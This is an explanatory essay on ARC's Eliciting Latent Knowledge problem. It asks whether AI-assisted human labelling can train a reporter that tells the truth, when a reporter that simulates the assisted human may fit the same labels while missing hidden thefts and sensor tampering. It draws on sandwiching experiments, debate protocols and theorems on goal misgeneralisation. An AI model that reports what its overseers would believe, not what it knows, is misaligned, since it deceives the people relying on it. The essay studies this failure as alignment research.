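If the problem is that gradient descent finds concepts people don't share, developers could try to prevent that. A proposal sent to ARC, which its author called a hand-wavy "stub", was to add a term to the loss that rewards the predictor for thinking in a human-compatible way. In a simplified version, the model scores better the easier its "digital brain" is for people to study and the more interesting things they find there. A model with neurons that correspond to diamonds, robbers and sensors would then score better than one whose neurons correspond to nothing familiar. Developers could train the predictor hard without its concepts drifting away from human ones.

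ARC answered that the gradient descent argument already covers this idea. The model that predicts best may be one that nobody can understand, so forcing the predictor to use human concepts could make it predict worse. If it did, a developer who left out the extra term would get the better system. The proposal might still work in practice if the loss of performance is small and developers agree not to take the more dangerous option of leaving the term out. ARC wanted a method that doesn't depend on either condition.

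ARC treats the way the predictor trains as more or less fixed and looks for ways to change the reporter. Changing the reporter can also require more computation, but the effect on the total is smaller if the reporter takes less computation to train. Suppose that training the reporter takes about a tenth as much computation as training the predictor. Doubling the reporter's computation then raises the total from 110 units to 120, an increase of about 9%, while doubling the predictor's raises it from 110 to 210. A constraint on concepts applies to the predictor, and it may also make some levels of performance unreachable with any reasonable amount of computation, which is another reason to change the reporter instead.

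Rewarding the model for containing interesting things may also produce neurons that look interesting but do nothing. The developers would want to reward only neurons that play a part in the model's predictions, but ARC had no definition of "playing a part" that would exclude the others. ARC thought the proposal might succeed if people were good enough at studying the model, but then most of the credit would belong to the advances that made them so good.

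To rescue the proposal in the worst case, its defender would have to show that for every alien model there is a human-comprehensible one that performs as well. ARC expected that the only way to argue for this would be to show how to construct an interpreted version of any given model, with the same behaviour and similar complexity. This is close to the general method that the builder lacked.

### People with a chatbot, against people and chatbots alone

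Most of these arguments rest on intuitions about what people could learn. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) described a way to measure this and ran a first experiment. Their design, called sandwiching, came from Ajeya Cotra, who co-wrote the ARC report. Researchers choose a task that a model can do better than ordinary people but worse than experts. The ordinary people use the model to do the task as reliably as they can, without help from the experts, who only judge the results at the end. The non-experts are in the same position as the vault's operator, who has a capable but untrustworthy assistant and no direct way to check its answers.

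Bowman and colleagues used a simplified version of this. They replaced the experts with answer keys to multiple-choice questions, and participants could only chat with the model, not retrain it or look inside it. One task used exam questions from MMLU, a benchmark that covers specialised subjects up to professional level. In the other, participants had five minutes to answer a question about a short story of about 5,000 words, which normally takes 15 to 30 minutes to read. The model had 52 billion parameters and was trained as a helpful chat assistant. Each task had five paid participants, who answered 100 questions with the model and then a different 100 without it.

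The results below leave out one participant per task because they already had the skills the model was supposed to supply. Working alone, they scored 84% on the exam questions and 89% on the reading task, both higher than the model's best result.

| Who answered | Exam questions | Timed reading |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Four people alone, combined vote | 66.0% | 50.0% |
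| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| One person with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with the model, combined vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts, published estimates | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People using the model scored about 10 percentage points higher than the model's best result on both tasks. The model's help closed about 55% of the gap between unaided people and the estimated expert score on the exam questions, and about 63% on the reading task. The expert scores are rough. The exam score is a guess at how a committee of specialists would do, and the reading score comes from people who had no time limit.

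The help took little human effort. Participants exchanged about 11 turns with the model per exam question and about six per reading question. On the exam questions, they also restarted the conversation twice on average, which let them check whether the model would give the same answer again. They learned to trust the model on single facts and to distrust it on arithmetic and long chains of reasoning. Several found it useful to ask separately whether each answer option was true. In the reading task, they asked the model for quotations and looked them up in the story.

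The reading task may have shown a larger gain than the exam questions, 28 points against 18, partly because people could check the AI's claims against the text. A reader can find a quoted passage in seconds, but someone who knows no law has little to check a legal claim against. The tasks also differ in other ways, including how badly people did alone, so this explanation is tentative. If it is right, the vault is more like the exam questions, because a thief can fake the footage that the operator would check.

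The study gives less reason to think people can tell when the help has failed. With the model, participants went from slightly underconfident to slightly overconfident on the exam questions, as their average confidence rose from 54% to 80% while their accuracy rose from 57% to 75%. Bowman and colleagues sometimes saw them accept false claims because the model made the claims sound confident and plausible. The combined vote reached its maximum confidence of 99% on 84 of the exam questions and was right on 81% of those. On the reading task, it reached that level on 89 questions and was right on 88%. A team that kept only these answers as labels would discard few questions, but roughly one label in five would be wrong on the exam questions and one in eight on the reading task. Christiano and colleagues hope for error rates so low that the whole training set contains no mistakes.

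The model is now several years old, and a current assistant would do much better on the same questions, so the accuracy figures are mainly of historical interest. The design also has limits that a better model wouldn't remove. The participants saw the correct answer after each question, which showed them which ways of using the model worked, but an operator at the frontier of knowledge would get no such feedback. The feedback seems to have taught the participants little, since their accuracy improved by only 0.7% on average between the first and second half of the assisted questions. Leaving out the two strongest participants also makes it harder to see cases in which help makes no difference.

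More importantly for the reporter, the study measured correct answers, but the understanding gap is what the model knew and failed to pass on. Participants could obtain only the answers the model gave to their questions. Bowman and colleagues think that better incentives or tools for looking inside the model could probably draw out a good deal more. The answer key showed when a participant using the model was wrong, but not whether the model had represented the right answer in its activations. Participants had fresh help with each question, and the study didn't test what they remembered, so it provides very little evidence about teaching an operator once and letting them label alone.

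Explanations can also do harm. Bowman and colleagues cite earlier research by Bansal and colleagues, which found that simple explanations without back-and-forth tended to make people trust an AI system too much, and so made the human-AI team perform worse. Teams also did worse when the system gave its answer before the person had tried the problem. A labelling team could avoid some of this by having the operator record an answer before consulting the assistants. But if an attack depends on physics the operator has never heard of, that first answer would carry no information, and the final label would depend entirely on the explanation.

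### Arguments that hide their flaws

The participants were sensible to distrust long chains of reasoning, but their distrust makes things harder for debate and amplification, which break a hard question into parts that people can check. Christiano and colleagues list several obstacles to such proposals, including the obfuscated arguments problem, in which an argument reaches a false conclusion even though every part looks fine and nobody can find the flaw.

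For example, suppose a very large number is the product of two secret primes. A dishonest debater claims that it is prime, divides the possible factors into a million ranges, and asserts of each range that it contains no factor. One of these assertions is false. The honest debater can run a quick test to show that the number isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal the factors, and no known method can find factors of that size in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer. So the honest debater can't tell the judge which assertion is false. The dishonest debater doesn't know either, and didn't need to know to make the argument.

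In this case, the honest debater could win by explaining the quick test. The problem becomes serious if there is no such shortcut, and the honest debater is confident only because training on a lot of data has made it a good judge of such claims. Knowledge found by gradient descent may often be like this. The predictor may have good grounds to predict a theft under a plan, but the assistants can't point to the step where the diamond disappears.

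The judge can't solve the problem with a general rule. If the judge rejects every long argument that an opponent insists contains a mistake somewhere, a dishonest opponent can defeat sound arguments by insisting the same. If the judge accepts every argument in which nobody can find a mistake, false claims can win. Doubting each step a little doesn't help much either. An argument with 200 steps, each of which seems 99% certain, has only about a 13% chance of being sound throughout if the errors are independent. But the judge would also get 13% for a correct argument of that length, and so would have to reject most of what the assistants could usefully explain.

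Prover-estimator debate, a 2025 protocol, addresses this by changing what the honest side has to do. One AI system, the prover, breaks a claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives each smaller claim a probability instead of having to find the false one. The prover can win only by showing that some of these probabilities are wrong. In the example with the large number, the estimator could give each of the million ranges a small chance of containing a factor, with the chances adding up to one. To beat these estimates, the prover would have to know more than the estimator about where the factor is, and it doesn't. Under certain assumptions, an honest debater can then win with about as much computation as its opponent uses, whereas earlier protocols could force it to solve a practically impossible problem.

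The main assumption is that a prover with a true claim has a stable argument for it, meaning one whose conclusion doesn't change if the probabilities of its parts shift slightly. An argument that a number is prime because each of a million ranges contains no factor isn't stable, since an error of one in a million per range is enough to overturn it. Many facts about the vault may well have a stable argument, such as a short account of how the thief gets the diamond through the door. But if the predictor expects the theft because of thousands of weak correlations, there may be no stable argument, and the operator would have to label the episode without one.

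## The reporter that simulates the assisted human

Episodes that the operator can't label correctly should stay out of the training set. The labels then don't determine how the reporter will answer in those episodes, and at least one reporter with a perfect training score answers incorrectly there. Christiano and colleagues construct this reporter by taking the human simulator from the baseline and having it simulate the assisted human instead.

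### How it reaches an answer

Suppose a superhuman AI has proposed a plan for the vault, and the humans ask whether the diamond will still be there afterwards. The reporter works in three steps:

1. From the predictor's internal state, it extracts only what a human could see: the first part of the video, the planned actions and the forecast for the rest of the video.
2. It does best-effort inference from this evidence, using everything the assisted human knows, to work out what probably happened to the diamond.
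3. It gives that conclusion as its answer.

The exact version in the Game of Life needs only one change. The unaided human's probabilities H give way to the assisted human's, written H⁺:

Simulator of the assisted human: Σc P(c) · Σh H⁺(h | counts(c)) · [object in h]

AI help makes H⁺ more accurate than H, but the predictor's grid histories still enter only through their counts.

The post *Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* points out that the problem doesn't lie in the reporter's goals. Removing every incentive to flatter people would therefore leave this reporter unchanged.

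### Why it matches every label

The operator already knows what their plan was for, but the reporter can infer it. In the training episode where the assisted operator corrupts the camera's memory, for example, the reporter has the same list of actions and knows the fact about transistors that the assistants taught the operator. If it checks the actions against that fact, it finds the attack and answers "no", which matches the operator's label.

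The reporter might still miss an attack that the operator planned. But by the argument Christiano and colleagues gave for the unaided version, this should happen only when the predictor has missed the attack too, and then the direct translator has no theft to report either. So no correctly labelled episode gives the translator an advantage. In one sense the simulator is the better model of the labels, because every label came from a human's conclusion.

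Many other reporters would also match the labels. One could answer correctly in every year except 2022 and output "banana" in that year. Christiano and colleagues set such cases aside because they expect realistic regularisation (techniques such as early stopping, which make a model less likely to fit arbitrary patterns) to remove them. The simulator is harder to dismiss because it applies one sensible rule to every episode.

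It fails when the theft depends on something in the understanding gap. Suppose the assistants have taught the operator one way to corrupt the camera's memory, but the predictor also uses a property of transistors that they never explained. The vault's AI finds a plan that exploits this property under conditions that look harmless even to the assisted operator. The predictor infers that the memory will be corrupted, so it forecasts an intact image. The direct translator finds the diamond in the thief's pack and answers "no". The simulator sees a diamond in the forecast and actions that don't match any attack the assisted human knows, so it answers "yes".

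### A thousand hidden thefts

As an invented example, suppose there are 1,000 possible thefts after which the camera still shows the diamond. Unaided humans can detect 600 of them from the footage and the actions. Assisted humans can detect these and 300 more. Only the predictor detects the last 100. The operator stages the 900 thefts that assisted humans can detect, labels them all correctly, and adds them to the training set. The table shows how often each reporter wrongly answers that the diamond is safe.

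| Reporter | Errors on the 900 thefts in training | Errors on the 100 thefts in the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator of the unaided human | 300 | 100 |
| Simulator of the assisted human | 0 | 100 |
| Direct translator | 0 | 0 |

As intended, the AI-assisted labels penalize the simulator of the unaided human, which gets a third of the training thefts wrong. But the other two reporters both get a perfect score on these labels, so a developer who looked only at training performance couldn't tell that one of them misses every theft in the gap.

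Now suppose that five of the 100 thefts end up in the training set. The operators don't understand how these thefts work, so they confidently label the diamond as safe. The simulator of the assisted human gives the same answer, so it still matches every label. The direct translator correctly answers that the diamond is gone, and this counts as an error in five of the 905 episodes, or about 0.6%. Training now favours the reporter that misses 100 thefts over the one that detects all 1,000.

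Further AI help could shrink the gap. Suppose it teaches the operators to detect 80 of the last 100 thefts, and they add these to the training set with correct labels. A reporter that still simulates the operators' earlier knowledge now gets 80 of 980 training thefts wrong, so training pushes it to learn what the operators have learned. The updated simulator and the direct translator then both get all 980 right. If the 80 are a random selection, they include on average four of the five mislabelled thefts, which the operators can then correct. The one remaining wrong label is enough to make the translator score worse than the simulator in training.

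AI help thus reduces the number of thefts on which the two reporters disagree, from 100 to 20 in this example. But they still agree in training, because an episode gets a reliable label only if the operator understands it, and in that case a reporter that simulates the operator also gives the correct answer.

### Why the search finds the thefts that remain

The vault searches for plans whose forecasts look good and, once a reporter is added, also requires the reporter to give the right answers. This rules out the thefts that the reporter detects but leaves the others as candidates alongside the safe plans. Twenty undetected thefts out of 1,000 are therefore more of a concern than they might seem if the vault chose its plans at random.

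Suppose the search finds 1,025 plans whose forecasts show the diamond on its pedestal. Of these, 1,000 are the hidden thefts and 25 protect the diamond. The search rejects every plan for which the reporter answers that the diamond is gone, then picks at random from the rest, which all look equally good.

| Reporter | Thefts still in the running | Safe plans | Chance of picking a theft |
|---|---|---|---|
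| Simulator of the unaided human | 400 | 25 | 94% |
| Simulator of the assisted human | 100 | 25 | 80% |
| Simulator of the assisted human after further help | 20 | 25 | 44% |
| Direct translator | 0 | 25 | 0% |

After the further help, the reporter detects 98% of the thefts, but the search still picks a theft nearly half the time. If only one theft went undetected, the chance of picking it would be about 4%. These figures depend on the number of safe plans, and with thousands of safe plans the search would pick a theft much less often. The danger is greatest when the task is so hard that few plans succeed, which is also when an owner has most reason to use a superhuman AI.

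The result could also be worse than a random pick. A real defence might leave the room in disorder, while a corrupted camera can show a perfect picture. If the rating model rates the perfect picture higher, the search will choose a theft whenever one remains among the options. As Christiano and colleagues point out, a reporter that simulates humans brings back the incentive to tamper with the sensors wherever tampering would fool the human.

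### What closing the gap would take

If the gap were empty, the simulator would be harmless, because it would give the same answer as the direct translator to every question.

The operator needs more than a good general education for this. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes two worlds with identical camera footage. In one the diamond is safe, and in the other someone has hacked the camera and stolen the diamond. A human simulator gives the same answer for both worlds, while the direct translator tells them apart. A simulator of the assisted human can tell them apart only if the actions also differ in a way that the assisted human understands. The gap therefore includes particular facts about an episode as well as general facts about physics or software.

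The most radical way to close this gap would be for humans to adopt the best model that gradient descent can find. Christiano and colleagues consider a speculative method called imitative generalisation, which searches for the change to the human's Bayes net that lets humans, with AI help, make the best predictions, while penalising changes that humans find improbable. If the method worked, humans would no longer be at a disadvantage because science is slower than gradient descent. But the best net might have no variables for diamonds or robbers, or might keep the old names and change what they stand for. The humans could then predict the video very well but be unable to answer a question about the diamond, because they wouldn't know which parts of the net correspond to it. Christiano and colleagues compare this to receiving the code of a simulation that contains our universe. People might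 immediately recognise the right correspondence if they saw it, but they want a procedure that would identify it in any net. Without one, the humans can only label the cases they are sure of and train a reporter on those, which could again produce either a translator or a human simulator.

### The surprised operator

One objection is that the reporter would detect the theft even if it simulates a human. In training, the operator who answers the questions also devised the plan, so a reporter that simulates this operator should infer what the operator had to know to devise it. If the actions exploit an obscure property of transistors, the operator presumably knew about that property, and would also know that the diamond is gone. The reporter should then answer "no", even though no real operator could have planned the attack.

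The inference looks strong when we put numbers on it. Suppose, again for illustration, that the attack needs 100 switches in exactly the right positions. An operator setting them at random would succeed with probability 1 in 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 10³⁰. Even if the reporter starts with only a one in a billion chance that the operator secretly knows about the property and would use it, that explanation is still about 10²¹ times more likely than luck.

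Christiano and colleagues imagine an operator who carries out an attack by accident and is surprised by it. They agree that, with realistic uncertainty, an accident is not really the most likely explanation when the actions fit the attack so well, but they give two reasons why the reporter may still miss the theft.

Their first reason is that the training set contains no plan that would be astronomically unlikely to come from an operator who knows what the assisted operator knows. A reporter that treats an unexplained plan as an accident therefore gives the same answers throughout training as one that infers hidden knowledge from it. Christiano and colleagues consider the surprised operator a very plausible way for a model to generalise when it first meets such a plan.

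The other reason is that the best explanation might lead to an even worse answer. They suggest that someone may have killed the operator, and that a more intelligent AI now makes the decisions. If the reporter initially gives this a one in a million chance, it is a thousand times more likely than secret knowledge in the example above. A reporter that predicts the label would then have to predict what this AI would enter, and nothing ensures that the AI would enter the truth. The explanation is also partly correct, since an AI did choose the plan.

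Another problem with the objection is that the plan looks remarkable only to someone who knows about the property. To an assisted human who doesn't, the 100 switch positions look like any other setting with no particular effect. A reporter that uses only the assisted human's knowledge therefore has no basis for treating their discovery as surprising. To detect the coincidence, it would have to use the predictor's model of transistors. It would then already be doing part of what the translator does, and might well answer correctly. The objection therefore describes another reporter that training could produce, but doesn't show that training would produce it.

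### Honesty and misgeneralisation in causal influence diagrams

The examples so far depend on a particular story about the vault, but the two theorems of Friedl and colleagues are more general. They use causal influence diagrams, which are Bayes nets with three kinds of variable: chance variables describe the environment, decision variables represent the agent's choices, and utility variables measure what the training rewards. Arrows into a decision come from the variables the agent can observe when it decides. All other variables are latent for the agent.

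In the vault example, let Y be where the diamond is, D the reporter's answer and E where the evaluator believes the diamond is. The training utility U is 1 if D matches E and 0 otherwise. The developers can't observe Y, so no arrow runs directly from Y to U. Y affects U only through whatever evidence reaches the evaluator.

AI help can add such evidence. Friedl and colleagues give the example of Neptune, which astronomers had inferred from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus before Johann Galle saw it through a telescope in 1846. In the diagram, the telescope adds an arrow into Galle's decision. An assistant that gave the evaluator a new observation would likewise add an arrow into E. Friedl and colleagues note that developers may improve their feedback this way, but doubt that developers will ever be able to directly observe every fact of interest.

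The paper distinguishes truthfulness from honesty. An answer y is truthful if Y = y. It is honest if, in the agent's own model of the world A:

Pr_A(Y = y | what the agent observes) ≥ Pr_A(Y = ŷ | what the agent observes), for every value ŷ

For example, a football referee may rely on linesmen who are right 99% of the time. A referee who repeats one of their mistaken calls is honest but not truthful. Friedl and colleagues prove that honesty and truthfulness coincide for sufficiently capable agents whose observations determine the right answer. Rewarding true answers would then also reward honest ones, if the evaluator can recognise the truth.

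The trouble comes from two possible utility functions, one that rewards the answer that is most probably true and one that rewards agreement with the evaluator. A training environment is ambiguous between them if the same policies are optimal for both under all the conditions that occur in training. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent performs optimally in training but pursues a different goal under new conditions, where it is just as competent but does very badly by the original standard. Friedl and colleagues call an agent that always gives the evaluator's best guess an "evaluation simulator". It corresponds to ARC's human simulator, except that the evaluator can be something other than a single person, such as a human with a team of AI debaters.

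The main theorem relies on this ambiguity and assumes that the evaluator errs only outside training. The proof considers an agent that optimises agreement with the evaluator everywhere. In training, this agent is also optimal when judged by the truth, because the evaluator's best guess there is always the best guess about the truth. So a training method that might produce any agent that performs optimally in training might produce this one, which answers wrongly wherever the evaluator is wrong. In the example with the 1,000 thefts, the 900 are the training conditions and the 100 are those where the evaluator errs.

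The theorem about learnable mistakes applies to the five mislabelled thefts. A mistake is learnable if, given what the agent observes, the best guess about the evaluator's verdict differs from the best guess about the truth. A direct translator that had memorised the five exceptions would also fit the labels in a finite training set. But under the theorem the agent must be an evaluation simulator throughout, because the theorem requires it to keep maximising agreement with the evaluator however conditions change.

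Besides the shared set of variables, the results rest on several assumptions:

- Each question refers unambiguously to one of these variables.
- The agent is never mistaken about what it observes.
- In the definition of the reward, the evaluator has a correct model of the world and can err only for lack of evidence. Friedl and colleagues call this overly optimistic. An operator who has never heard of a property of transistors is worse off than this evaluator.
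- The theorem about learnable mistakes also relies on earlier work showing that agents which adapt well enough to every change must have learned a nearly correct causal model. It covers almost all diagrams with one decision and one utility, as long as the best policy depends on the circumstances and the answer affects nothing but the reward.

The last condition, which the main theorem doesn't need, fits a reporter that trains on recorded episodes, because its answers can't change what happened. It doesn't fit the vault in operation, where the reporter's answers help decide which plan the vault carries out.

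The main theorem depends most on its condition that the training method is indifferent between the agents. Friedl and colleagues call a method indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it may produce either. The conclusion that training "may" produce the simulator is therefore close to the assumption. The proof adds that the simulator is among the agents with optimal performance. This holds for any evaluator that is perfect in training and fallible elsewhere, however much AI help it has had. The proof doesn't show that real training methods are indifferent. Friedl and colleagues also assume that every agent makes the best possible use of its model of the world, so their theorems leave out how much computation an answer takes. Gradient descent may well favour whichever reporter is easier to learn or needs less computation.

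## When simulating the assisted human is cheaper than telling the truth

When two reporters fit the labels equally well, the choice between them depends on the preferences of the training process, which usually favour simple or fast models. Developers strengthen these preferences when they penalise large parameters or stop training early. Christiano and colleagues add such a penalty to the quantity that gradient descent minimises:

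Total loss = loss on the labels + λ · cost of the reporter

λ sets how much the cost counts. If the direct translator and the simulator of the assisted human both have zero loss on the labels, the cheaper one has the lower total, however small λ is. Cost can also outweigh a small difference on the labels. With λ at 0.1, a simulator that loses 0.001 on the labels still has the lower total if it costs over 0.01 less than the translator.

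### Two kinds of cost

The length of a reporter's description is the amount of information needed to specify it, roughly the number of parameters it uses. Its computing time is the number of steps it takes to answer a question. A reporter can be low on one measure and high on the other. A table that stores an answer to every possible question would be enormously long but quick to use. A program that simulates every atom in the vault could be short, because all atoms obey the same few laws, but it would take a very long time to run.

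Predictors can differ in the same way. Christiano and colleagues consider one whose Bayes net has a huge number of variables but is easy to describe, because the same parameters recur throughout the net. They add that even a predictor that models the world as atoms must specify which arrangements of atoms are likely at the start. That specification is bound to be complex, since it includes all the predictor's information about human psychology.

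A penalty on parameters favours reporters with short descriptions, while a limit on layers favours reporters that answer quickly. Training could therefore select the translator under one constraint and the simulator of the assisted human under the other.

### Which reporter has the shorter description

At first sight, the translator seems to need less than the simulator. It needs a rule for recognising each human concept in the predictor's internal state, such as a rule for finding diamonds. The simulator needs the whole human model, including how all the concepts relate to each other, as well as a method of inference and a way to extract what a human would see. The translator's advantage looks even larger if humans only ever ask about the diamond, because it then needs only the rule for diamonds. The simulator still needs almost everything, since a human's belief about the diamond can depend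 on anything they know about cameras, screens and thieves.

Christiano and colleagues answer that this advantage disappears as the predictor grows. The simulator's length depends on the human's model, which stays the same size, while the translator's length depends on how human concepts appear in the predictor, which can get more complicated with no obvious limit. Suppose the question is how many people are in a room. If the predictor represents the room as solid objects, the rule for counting people may be short. If it represents the room as molecules, the rule also has to specify which molecules make up a person, and it gets longer again if the predictor uses atoms or fields. For a large enough predictor, the translator is longer than the simulator even if it answers only this one question.

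They concede that the example isn't very realistic, and that it couldn't continue forever because the physical world is only finitely complex. But other mismatches between the two models could have the same effect. They also find it plausible that translation is already quite complex for existing neural networks, whose inner workings look complicated.

Christiano's earlier post, *Answering questions honestly given world-model mismatches*, makes the comparison more formally. It compares two complete systems that share an AI's model of the world and a set of rules for answering questions in ordinary language. The honest system also needs a map from states of the AI's model to states of the human's model, while the system that copies humans needs the human's model itself. Since the AI's model and the map together largely determine the human's model, the honest system gets most of that model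 without specifying it separately. The comparison then depends on whether it takes more information to pick out the right map or the human's model.

Christiano suspects that specifying the map takes more information than specifying the human's model. People may have arrived at their model roughly by searching for simple models that predict well, in which case a preference for simplicity already favors it. He sees no reason why the right map should stand out among all possible maps in the same way. But he calls this argument shaky. The map might be simple, or it might narrow down the human's model enough to make up for its own complexity. He thought it worth working through specific examples to check that the problem is real.

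### Which reporter answers faster

The translator also seems to need less computing time than the simulator, because it looks up the answer, while the simulator has to do inference in the human's model to answer even a simple question. But if the predictor's net has 10¹³ variables, the translator may have to check a large number of them for almost any question, which can take a long time even if each check is quick. If simulation always took the same time, it would be faster than translation for a large enough predictor.

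Simulation can take longer than translation, however, because the translator can reuse a lot of inference that the predictor has already done. To forecast the camera image after a break-in, for example, the predictor has to work out which software vulnerability the thief exploited. The translator uses this result directly, while the simulator keeps only the actions and the footage, so it has to find the vulnerability again. A larger predictor can solve harder problems of this kind, and the simulator then has to solve them too or score worse in training. The translator's time advantage may therefore grow with the predictor, even if the human's model stays the same.

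No simulator could do all the inference that the human's model allows, as the example of the operator's encrypted text showed. If the operator used a 128-bit key, there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible keys, and a computer testing a trillion per second would need about 10¹⁹ years to try them all.

The encrypted text probably doesn't lower the simulator's score relative to the translator's, because the predictor can't read it either, so the translator has no answer to report. Both reporters also do equally well on problems they can both solve. The translator gains an advantage only from problems that the predictor has solved and that would take the simulator too much computation to solve again. Best-effort inference is therefore enough for the simulator, even if it would do badly on harder problems that never come up in training.

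Christiano and colleagues aren't sure whether realistic training sets contain problems that give the translator this advantage. If the sets don't, simulation time stays bounded, and translation becomes slower than simulation once the predictor is large enough. They consider this counterexample less conclusive than the one about description length, because someone might design training episodes in which translation is much faster. Those episodes would have to be hard in a way that makes translation save more time than any other shortcut the simulator might use.

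### What AI help changes: a simple cost model

AI help makes the human's model larger, so simulating the human should take more computation. Entrants to the Alignment Research Center's prize contest proposed using AI assistants, and the Center replied that its human simulator already represents the limit of a process in which AI helps humans train another AI, which helps humans train the next one, and so on. It conceded that this stronger simulator might be too slow or too complex, or might even answer every question correctly. But showing this would take a new argument about why the simulator is complex and why that complexity matters for predicting the training labels.

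A rough calculation with made-up numbers can show what such an argument would have to establish. Suppose that simulating an unaided human takes 1,000 units of computation per answer, and that translation takes one millionth of a unit for each variable in the predictor's net. With a million variables, translation takes 1 unit, far less than simulation. With a billion, both take 1,000 units. With 10¹³, translation takes 10 million units, 10,000 times as much as simulation.

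The crossing point depends heavily on how much of the net the translator has to look at. If reusing the predictor's inference made the computation needed for translation grow only with the square root of P, translation would take about 3 units at 10¹³ variables and wouldn't reach 1,000 until 10¹⁸. The crossing may also come later in a real network than in a tidy Bayes net. As a caricature, Christiano and colleagues imagine a method that works for nets with up to 10⁹ parameters and for a messy AI with up to 10¹², because most of the messy AI's parameters don't belong to a single model of the world.

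To include AI help, suppose that the size of the assisted human's model grows in proportion to P^g. If g is 0, people understand no more when the predictor gets larger. If g is 1, their model keeps pace with the predictor's, though it may still be much smaller. Let the cost of simulation grow as the size of the assisted human's model to the power p, and let the cost of translation grow as P^q. Then:

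Cost of simulation ∝ (P^g)^p = P^(g·p)

Cost of translation ∝ P^q

For large P, simulation takes less compute than telling the truth whenever g·p is less than q. In the table below, q is 1 and both reporters use 1,000 units of compute when the predictor has a billion variables. The table compares them after the predictor has grown 10,000 times larger, to 10¹³ variables.

| g | p | g·p | Cost of simulation | Cost of translation |
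|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | any | 0 | 1,000 | 10 million |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 100,000 | 10 million |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 10 million | 10 million |
| 0.5 | 3 | 1.5 | 1 billion | 10 million |

With g at 0.5, the assisted human's model is 100 times larger than when it had a billion variables. If the computation needed for simulation grows only in proportion to that model, AI help makes simulation take 100 times more computation, but translation still takes 100 times more than simulation. With AI help, translation takes less computation than simulation only if inference becomes much harder as the human's model grows.

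This gives more reason for hope about computing time than about description length. Describing a model twice as large takes at most about twice as much information, so for length p is at most about 1. AI help can then reverse the comparison for large predictors only if people's understanding grows at least as fast as the translator. For computing time, p can be well above 1, because inference can get harder much faster than the number of variables increases. Best-effort inference lowers p, since the simulator only has to solve the problems that come up in training.

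The need to stay competitive limits g. Suppose the computation for training the predictor is proportional to P, and the developer lets the computation budget for AI assistants grow as P^0.8. If each fact takes the same computation to teach at every size, g can be at most 0.8, and p must be at least 1.25 for simulation to end up taking as much computation as translation. If the computation needed to teach a fact also rises, say as P^0.3, then g is at most 0.5 and p must be at least 2. Going from a billion variables to 10¹³ would then multiply the budget by about 1,600 and the computation per fact by about 16, so people could learn only about 100 times as much.

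A low g hurts the strategy in two ways. It leaves people further behind the predictor, so the simulator makes more mistakes, and it keeps simulation easy, so training is more likely to produce a simulator. Under this model, small experiments could also be misleading. When g·p is less than q, translation is easier than simulation below the crossing point, so a team that tested its method on small predictors could get an honest reporter every time, then get a simulator with its first large predictor.

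The model leaves out at least one effect that favours the translator. When g is 0, it assumes that simulation takes a fixed amount of computation, but a better predictor might require the simulator to do more computation within the same human model. The first row of the table therefore assumes that the inference problems in training stay manageable, which Christiano and colleagues were unsure about.

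### What the simulator has to copy

The form of the help affects both g and p, because the simulator has to reproduce only whatever determines the labels.

If the assistants teach the operator everything before labelling begins, the simulator can copy what the operator has learned. The assistants may have needed a million experiments to discover the fact about transistors, but the fact itself might fit in a paragraph. The simulator needs that paragraph and ordinary human reasoning, not the experiments, the assistants or the lessons. One person's memory also limits the size of the copied model. The labels can therefore take fairly little computation to simulate, even if the teaching took a lot.

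If the operator gets fresh help with every question, the label depends on a debate or a tree of subquestions as well as on the operator. In the discussion of his earlier post *A problem and three ideas*, Christiano describes amplification as the only scalable way to add a meaningful amount of complexity to the labelling. He argues that a machine-learning system can't predict itself very well. If the labels come from an interaction between copies of a system like the one in training, predicting them means trying to win a game with many players who are all about as capable as the predictor. He hopes this is more complicated than answering honestly.

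The simulator may not need to work through each step of the assistance if it can predict the result. Suppose a person splits a question into ten subquestions, and the assistants split each of these into ten more, down to a third level. The full tree contains 1,111 questions. But amplification trains a model to predict the combined answer directly. If this training succeeds, the model answers in one step, and a reporter could do the same. Similarly, if a team saves human time by training a model to predict a debate judge's verdicts, then predicting those verdicts takes no more compute than running that model. Methods that make it practical for the developer to provide help on each question therefore also make it practical for the simulator to predict the result of that help.

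Christiano has a similar worry about assistants that collect new evidence, for instance by designing better sensors. If the assistants are as complex as the model in training and use all that complexity to design ingenious observations, honest answers might become simpler than simulated ones. But he suspects that a simulator could use itself as a stand-in for the assistants and work out how their contest with an attacker would end, without working through the details. He guesses that this kind of help either works completely, because no attacker can fool the sensors, or gives the translator only a modest, constant advantage.

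If the assistants inspect the predictor, the simulator can no longer work from the footage and the actions alone. Suppose they find a part of the predictor that tracks whether the camera's memory is corrupt, and the operator uses it when labelling. The simulator has to read the same part and interpret it as the assistants did. This is a form of translation, so in these cases the simulator has to do much of the translator's work.

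The simulator still needs to translate only the parts of the predictor's world model that the assistants could interpret, and it can keep inferring what a human would believe about everything else. The Alignment Research Center expected a similar mixture in a different proposal, which would compress the predictor's state before passing it to the reporter. It thought the best compressor would in practice do something like translation in some places and something more like human imitation in others. Inspecting the predictor therefore helps most where the assistants' interpretations cover the facts that matter for the diamond.

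### When the predictor already models people

So far we have assumed that the simulator learns how humans think from scratch, but it may be able to reuse the predictor's knowledge of human behaviour. Christiano and colleagues consider this almost inevitable if the predictor and the reporter train together. Christiano's *A problem and three ideas* gives this reuse as the main reason to expect a model to copy people. The machinery for predicting what people say already exists, but an honest reporter needs extra machinery to translate between the world model and ordinary language.

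Reuse makes the simulator's description shorter. If the numbers in the cost model measure description length, and reuse cuts the simulator's length from 1,000 units to 10, the crossing point falls from a billion variables to ten million. The reporter usually still has to spend computing time running the human model for each question, but sometimes the predictor has already run it. For example, if the forecast includes a guard watching the camera feed, the predictor may have worked out what the guard believes about the diamond. A simulator could then read off that belief as quickly as a translator could read off the diamond's location.

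Free-text answers, unlike yes-or-no answers, can further favor reporters that copy people. In the discussion of *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, a reader noted that an answer can have many correct wordings, and that predicting which one a human would choose takes a fairly good understanding of how people think. If the loss rewards exact wording, even an honest reporter needs part of a human model, so it has to add less to use that model to work out the answer too.

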